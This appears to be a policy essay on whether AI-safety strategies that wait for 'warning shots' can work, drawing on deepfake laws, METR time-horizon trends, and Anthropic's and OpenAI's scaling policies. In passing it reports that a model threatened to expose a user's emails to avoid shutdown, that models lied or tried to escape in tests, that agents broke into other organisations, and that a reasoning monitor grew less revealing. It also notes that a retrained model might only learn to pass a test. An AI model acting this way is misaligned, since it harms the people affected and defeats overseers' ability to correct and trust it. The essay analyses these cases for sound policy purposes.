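The nuclear example is also less encouraging than Krueger suggests. When governments recognised what the bomb could do, several built it. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed disarmament in 1946 but never agreed on terms, because the Americans wanted international controls in place before giving up their bombs and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. A hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests came in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In this case fear led to an arms race, and some of the most important restraints followed an event much like a warning shot.

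Politicians' fear of AI could lead to a race for a similar reason. If they were sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, rival governments would have nothing to gain by building it first and would share an interest in stopping. But suppose a president puts the chance of disaster at 10% and believes that whoever builds it first will dominate every other country. If the president also expects a rival to continue, stopping unilaterally would give up the chance to dominate and remove only part of the danger. Krueger's argument works best when leaders rate the danger very high or can verify that their rivals have stopped too.

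Many people do not consider the danger serious. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) likens the fear of extinction to the alarm over the pandemic. A reader of Krueger's essay objected that people hold many of their beliefs emotionally and seldom change them because of an abstract prediction. The reader agreed that a real disaster might be unnecessary, but thought people would need something equally visceral, such as a realistic scenario, a film or even a video game.

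*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to how AI is compared to nuclear weapons. It responds to a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The essay calls the analogy with the immediate effects of a nuclear attack "misleadingly simple" and warns that it could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, as a better comparison. If AI's dangers are similarly indirect, politicians may not feel the personal urgency that Krueger expects.

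COVID-19 provides a partial test, because it did threaten the powerful. Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, went into intensive care in April 2020, and President Trump was hospitalized that October. Both governments spent enormous sums on the emergency, but the pandemic laws Congress passed that year did little to prevent another pandemic. Personal danger may therefore do more to strengthen the response to a current disaster than the effort to prevent the next one. Krueger could fairly answer that neither leader expected the virus to kill everyone.

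The argument gives a good reason not to infer from the slow response to deepfakes that politicians would be as slow to protect themselves. But it depends on a belief that few of them have yet acted on, and it does not explain how frightened governments would agree on what to do.

### Why the record may make the theory look too strong

Anyone can understand why a fake nude harms a 14-year-old girl. Elliston Berry and her mother could explain the problem to a senator in one meeting, and the senator could see what to ask for. The evidence about frontier AI is much harder to judge, and companies control a lot of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even people who had seen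 the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in more than one way.

Harm would often be harder to attribute to AI, too. Scientists still disagree about the origins of the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. To blame AI for a new pandemic, investigators would have to find the origin of the virus and show that AI had made a material difference. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or the culprit might have divided the work among several models and accounts.

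People could also blame AI for an incident and still draw a conclusion that does nothing about the larger danger. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might answer that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have noticed. Either answer would turn the incident into a reason to build more capable AI, whereas nobody responded to the Swift deepfakes by arguing for better nudification tools.

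Deepfake abuse had no public defenders, whereas advanced AI has customers, investors and armies that want more of it. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%. Those robots are different from the most capable AI models, but they show why a frightening technology can keep public support. People who might otherwise fear armed machines can reasonably prefer to send them instead of soldiers.

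Legislators could also base deepfake laws on tested state laws covering authentic intimate images. For frontier AI they have some newer state laws and the EU's AI Act, but companies have no dependable technical fix that regulators could require. If Anyone Builds It compares AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They could then change the design, and six of the seven later moon-landing missions succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

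A law can order a website to delete a picture, but ordering a company to repair a fault is of little use if nobody can find the fault. The law can order the company to stop, which is simple to write but very expensive to obey. Krueger expects a frightened public to prefer this simple order because ordinary people would find it hard to trust a complicated system of technical rules. This is possible, but the cost would also give the companies their strongest reason to resist.

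The TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly left the companies that make AI tools alone. When Minnesota did target them, xAI sued and won an order that put the state's law on hold during the company's appeal. That dispute is probably a better guide to frontier regulation than the federal Act. It concerned a feature that xAI could switch off in one state, whereas limits on training or releasing the most capable models would affect a developer's main business.

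These differences matter more than the ones that make the record look too discouraging. More powerful victims, a sudden shock and frightened officials would mainly help get a danger noticed and taken seriously. The agent break-ins of July 2026 had already done much of that, yet more than four months later Congress had not passed a statute. A catastrophe on the scale of the invented hospital case might frighten legislators enough to overcome the companies' resistance. The deepfake record doesn't rule this out, but it contains no example of Congress imposing a large burden on AI developers.

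### Sixteen months of AI progress

A sixteen-month delay, like the one between the Swift images and the federal law, matters more when a technology is improving quickly.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works, since an AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

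*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these time horizons double about every 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. Over a lag *L*, a horizon with doubling time *d* grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), so a lag of 16 months allows about 4.4 doublings, or roughly 21-fold growth. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. Another 16 months of growth at the same rate would take that to more than 560 hours, or about fourteen 40-hour weeks.

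The delay before a law takes effect also matters. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would take effect eighteen months after enactment. Even if Congress passed it immediately, there would be time for exactly five doublings, or a 32-fold rise, before then.

The calculation illustrates the problem but does not forecast growth, because the doubling time keeps changing. METR (2026) earlier found that time horizons doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. At Greenblatt's rates, time horizons grew about sevenfold between the Swift images and the federal law. The same delay would allow three times as much growth at the rate of late 2026, and future growth could be faster or slower again.

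Small errors in the doubling time have large effects. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% either way would still change the 21-fold rise to anything from about 16-fold to 31-fold. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because one plausible kind of systematic error moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, an error that affected every model equally would not change the growth rate.

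A time horizon 21 times longer also does not mean that an AI is 21 times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

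The measure also covers only some kinds of work. METR's main tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers, and cautioned that other skills may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The tasks are an even less direct measure of danger. An AI could become much better at software without becoming more likely to escape control, or a small improvement could give it the last skill it needed to escape.

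The sixteen months are as uncertain as the doubling time. Congress passed its first COVID-19 law within days of the bill's introduction, and a deadly AI incident might produce similar speed, at least for emergency measures. Some laws also go out of date more slowly than the technology changes. A statute that lets a regulator block any dangerous model can apply to systems nobody had imagined when it passed, but a narrower one can soon be out of date, like the deepfake clause in the EU's 2024 directive.

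With deepfakes, legislators could correct such mistakes, as those in South Korea and the United Kingdom did. The changes came too late for earlier victims but could protect later ones. If an AI system permanently escaped human control during the delay, legislators might have no chance to amend the law.

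## Are safety strategies that rely on warning shots sound?

Waiting for a warning shot and trusting governments to respond well is not a sound strategy. Deepfakes caused visible harm for years, and most of the laws that followed were late, partial or both. Preparing to use a warning shot is more promising, because the governments that acted fastest already had a draft law or the legal power to act. But preparation achieves little if no warning comes in time, so it cannot replace trying to pass rules beforehand.

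People who rely on warning shots follow four strategies. They wait for stronger evidence before supporting strict rules, promise precautions that take effect when a danger sign appears, prepare laws for when a policy window opens, or stage demonstrations so that nobody has to suffer first. The AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have used all four.

### Waiting for stronger evidence

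In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accepted that governments might eventually need much stronger action on AI. But he thought this would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and enough detail about the danger to write rules against it. Until then he favoured limited rules, mainly laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. California and New York had already passed such laws with Anthropic's support.

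Amodei changed position within five months. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding rules modelled on aviation. Outside experts would test the most capable models, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown the danger such systems posed to computer security.

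By September, Amodei also wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance. He still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

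The evidence therefore persuaded one powerful person who had said in advance that it could. He first changed his mind because of a model's abilities, before the July break-ins became public. But the strategy also needs legislatures to respond quickly, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. Amodei himself worried in June that policymakers' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. Anyone who expects a delay of that length should ask for strict rules at least a year before they are needed, when the evidence will probably still be open to dispute.

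The January essay also never specified how much evidence would be enough. Amodei changed his position when the evidence changed, but a less candid executive could have kept asking for more. Anthropic's lobbying was more cautious than his essays, if Hashim was right that its draft bill was much weaker than FRONTIER.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution once a stated danger sign or capability appears. On paper, this is less vague than waiting for "stronger evidence". Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy also implied that the company would pause if it could not add them in time. Eleven other companies have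 since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund).

Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would work as warning shots without victims. When a model crossed one, the company would show governments the evidence and urge them to regulate. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this plan had mostly failed when it announced a rewritten policy in February. The old policy had led the company to build better safeguards, but the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high either. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company concluded that government action on safety was "not something that is happening organically as AI becomes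 more capable".

This admission is striking because Anthropic had partly relied on the warning-shot theory, but it also helped the company justify weakening its policy. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

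The promise had always been conditional. Williams and Freund found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Even so, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless.

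Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic would not keep. That is reasonable, but they also point out that Anthropic gave up the option of a pause, which would have been a credible sign that it thought the danger was serious and might have moved others to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable but releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect.

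In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. A company can therefore slow down alone for a short time, despite the reasoning of February. But no threshold required this delay, so people outside the company cannot count on another.

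OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, was seriously tested in August 2026. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, an unreleased model. The next day it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company acted much faster than any legislature could, and it did not wait for proof, which is sensible when a threshold is ambiguous.

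As a precaution, OpenAI also paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the highest thresholds. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. One of the August safeguards was a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety document for Astra describes a substantial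 decline in how well this reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

Competition affected OpenAI's promises as well. Fortune (2025) reported that the company said in 2025 it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If-then commitments therefore seem to work for precautions that a company can take even if its rivals don't. They are least dependable when the precaution is to stop, which would matter most in an emergency. A law with the same triggers would bind competitors too, but legislators would have to pass it first.

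### Preparing laws and institutions

People with otherwise very different views on AI policy agree that making use of a warning shot takes preparation. If Anyone Builds It, which calls for a halt to the development of more capable AI, argues that people who wish to make use of warning shots "must prepare now". Its uncomfortable example is the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted before September 11 and then used the attacks to justify. Amodei, who opposes a halt, described Anthropic's earlier policy work as partly an attempt to "tee up a fast reaction in the future".

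The record supports this strategy better than the other three. After the Biden robocall and the Grok scandal, governments moved quickly where they already had a law to interpret, a bill to revive or amendments to extend.

But having a bill drafted in advance is not enough. The DEFIANCE Act's supporters had one and still needed House leaders to schedule a vote. A law written in advance can also fail to cover the incident that happens. This may be true of the EU's AI Act if its research exemption applies to the agent break-ins. Opponents of strict rules can also prepare before an incident.

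Legislatures could prepare by putting if-then commitments into law. Anthropic has promised to publish proposals for a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk increases. If a legislature enacted such a ladder in advance, a regulator could move to the next step without waiting for another vote. Lawmakers who reject a strict rule today may also reject one that takes effect later, but a conditional rule requires little of companies until its trigger is met, which should weaken their opposition. The law would need clearer triggers than Anthropic managed to write for itself, or it would need to instruct the regulator to act when it cannot rule out the danger.

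### Staging demonstrations

Researchers can try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a controlled test, which would give a warning without the harm. In June 2025 Amodei described a test in which an Anthropic model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user cancelled a plan to shut it down. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he compared such tests to trying out aircraft in a wind tunnel. He used the results to argue for transparency rules and against a proposed ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI.

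A test result can serve as a warning shot only if people believe it indicates how the model will behave elsewhere. If Anyone Builds It recalls that around 2010 some people expected the world to notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the book describes the response as "a collective shrug". The behaviour was usually rare, the scenarios were contrived, and the models might have been playing a role. Developers also have an incentive to play down such findings, so the book predicts that experts will never agree on what any one of them means.

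"Shrug" is a little too strong, because several states have passed transparency laws, but nothing shows that the tests led to them. The deepfake record is also discouraging, since Congress did not pass a ban in response to the careful counts that researchers published in 2019 and 2020. The discovery of the ozone hole had far more effect, but it revealed damage that was already happening.

Demonstrations can also cause harm. The tests that led to the July break-ins have probably influenced Congress more than any successful demonstration has, because they affected other organisations.

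### The case for acting now

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore urges advocates to stop waiting for warning shots. Elmore often hears from allies that "we just have to hope for warning shots", and calls this a fantasy of easy, free support. Elmore responds to the old saying that regulation is written in blood by arguing that it "cannot be written in blood alone".

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that the warning would come from the wrong kind of AI. In their view, a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attack and leave people time to respond. Any disaster that people can learn from would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and governments might regulate only such systems. In If Anyone Builds It, they conclude that a weak AI's disaster would lead to a ban on superintelligence only if people were already worried about superintelligence.

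The disagreement with Amodei is clearest in how each side uses the example of aviation. Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the same agency to argue that AI lacks the understanding that makes aviation safe. Investigators study each crash until they understand it, and this has kept fatal accidents below one in twenty million flight hours. AI developers cannot yet explain their models' failures in that way. A regulator could still block a model that failed a test, but if the model passed after retraining, the regulator could not be confident that the fault was gone, because the model might only have learned to pass the test. If that problem is as serious as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, learning from incidents is a poor plan even if governments respond quickly.

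Acting now also has a weakness, because legislators would have to impose large burdens before a disaster. The governments that acted early on deepfakes mostly had an easy way to do so, such as extending an existing law. Stopping the development of frontier AI would be far more burdensome. The record therefore gives little reason to expect early success. But a failed campaign can leave behind a bill and experienced advocates, as the first DEFIANCE Act did, and both are needed to take advantage of a later policy window.

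### A simple model of success

The chance that a warning shot leads to success can be written as a product:

P(success) = P(an incident occurs) × P(it comes early enough) × P(people blame AI) × P(the response is adequate)

Each probability applies only if the earlier conditions hold. With the invented values 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the product is 0.063, or about 6%, even though no single value looks hopeless. The figure covers only success by this route, since a government might also pass an adequate law without any incident.

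Preparation mainly affects the last two factors. A law drafted in advance could raise the chance of an adequate response, and requiring companies to keep records and report failures could make it easier to trace an incident to AI. All the values in the table are invented.

| Preparation | Incident occurs | Early enough | Blamed on AI | Adequate response | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6% |
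| Law ready | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Law ready, records kept | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Perfect attribution and response | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 42% |

Modest preparation almost triples the chance of success, so it is well worth doing. But even perfect attribution and a perfect response cannot raise the chance above 42%, because in the other 58% of cases no incident comes early enough. Only rules adopted beforehand can help in those cases. Preparation can raise this limit a little, since a government that needs two months to act can use a later warning than one that needs sixteen.

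The first two factors also work against each other. An incident frightening enough to make a legislature act probably requires a fairly capable AI, and once such an AI exists, there may be little time left to legislate.

Even several incidents might not produce an adequate law. With the values in the first row, an incident that comes early enough has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of producing one. If five such incidents were independent, the chance that at least one led to an adequate law would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%.

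But incidents are not independent when the same obstacle can block all of them. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that Congress is willing to restrict AI developers at all, and that a willing Congress acts after 75% of incidents. A single incident still has a 15% chance of leading to restrictions, but five incidents have a combined chance of only about 20%, because an unwilling Congress ignores all of them. One failure also makes it more likely that Congress is unwilling, so the next incident's chance falls from 15% to about 4%.

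The DEFIANCE Act faced the same obstacle, the House, after both the Swift and Grok scandals. Elections can remove such an obstacle, and earlier incidents can leave useful laws in place, so later incidents may have a better chance of leading to regulation. Those changes deserve at least as much attention as the number of incidents.

### The costs of relying on harm

Even a good law comes too late for people already harmed, and deepfakes harmed many people during the seven years Congress took to pass a law against them.

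When legislators finally respond, they can write flawed laws in haste, which may explain why the TAKE IT DOWN Act provides no appeal and why Minnesota's nudification ban is so broad. They may also focus on the harm in the news and neglect others.

False or exaggerated alarms can damage advocates' credibility. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei blamed a political backlash partly on people who had demanded extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without enough evidence. By 2025, he wrote, politicians were paying more attention to AI's opportunities than to its risks. He may be right, but industry lobbying and a change of president could also explain the shift.

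Amodei now runs a similar risk. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If no such takeover has happened by September 2027, critics will probably quote the prediction against him, even though he didn't predict that a swarm would actually do it.

Warnings from companies are especially easy to dismiss. When Amodei called for binding rules in June, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of protecting its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should police itself.

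There is also something wrong with hoping for people to be hurt. A defender could argue that it is rational to prefer a small disaster to a large one, but only if the small one prevents the large one. With the invented values above, 85% of the incidents that come early enough would hurt people without producing an adequate law. Someone who thinks a minor disaster would be useful also has less reason to prevent it. Preparing for an incident does not raise the same moral problem, because it does not require wanting one. California's engineers, for example, drafted building rules to use after the next earthquake.

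### Would earlier rules have been better?

The best defence of waiting is that legislatures rarely act early and may write bad rules when they do. Amodei gives both reasons for Anthropic's earlier caution. In 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and even a willing legislature would not have known which tests or safeguards to require. He draws on Anthropic's experience of fixing a list of safety requirements in its own policy in advance. The requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the company's compliance work, while the list missed some of the largest risks. A company can revise its policy in a few months, but a bad statute may last for years. Frazier (2026), writing for Lawfare, similarly thought that Amodei's principles could lead to a more reasoned, evidence-based approach.

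The early deepfake bills partly support this defence, since neither Sasse's nor Clarke's would have helped most victims much. But experts pointed out many of the faults at the time, and by the end of 2020 the evidence of harm to ordinary women was public. Legislators could have written a good law then, and by waiting until 2025 they learned little that they needed to know.

Waiting was easier to justify for frontier AI in 2023, because nobody had yet seen AI agents break into other organisations. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then because researchers could not have learned much from such weak models. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to pausing research for its own sake, but a weaker reason for governments to wait. They could have used those years to hire experts, require companies to report failures, and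 give a regulator the power to block a dangerous model, all without knowing exactly what the first serious incident would look like.
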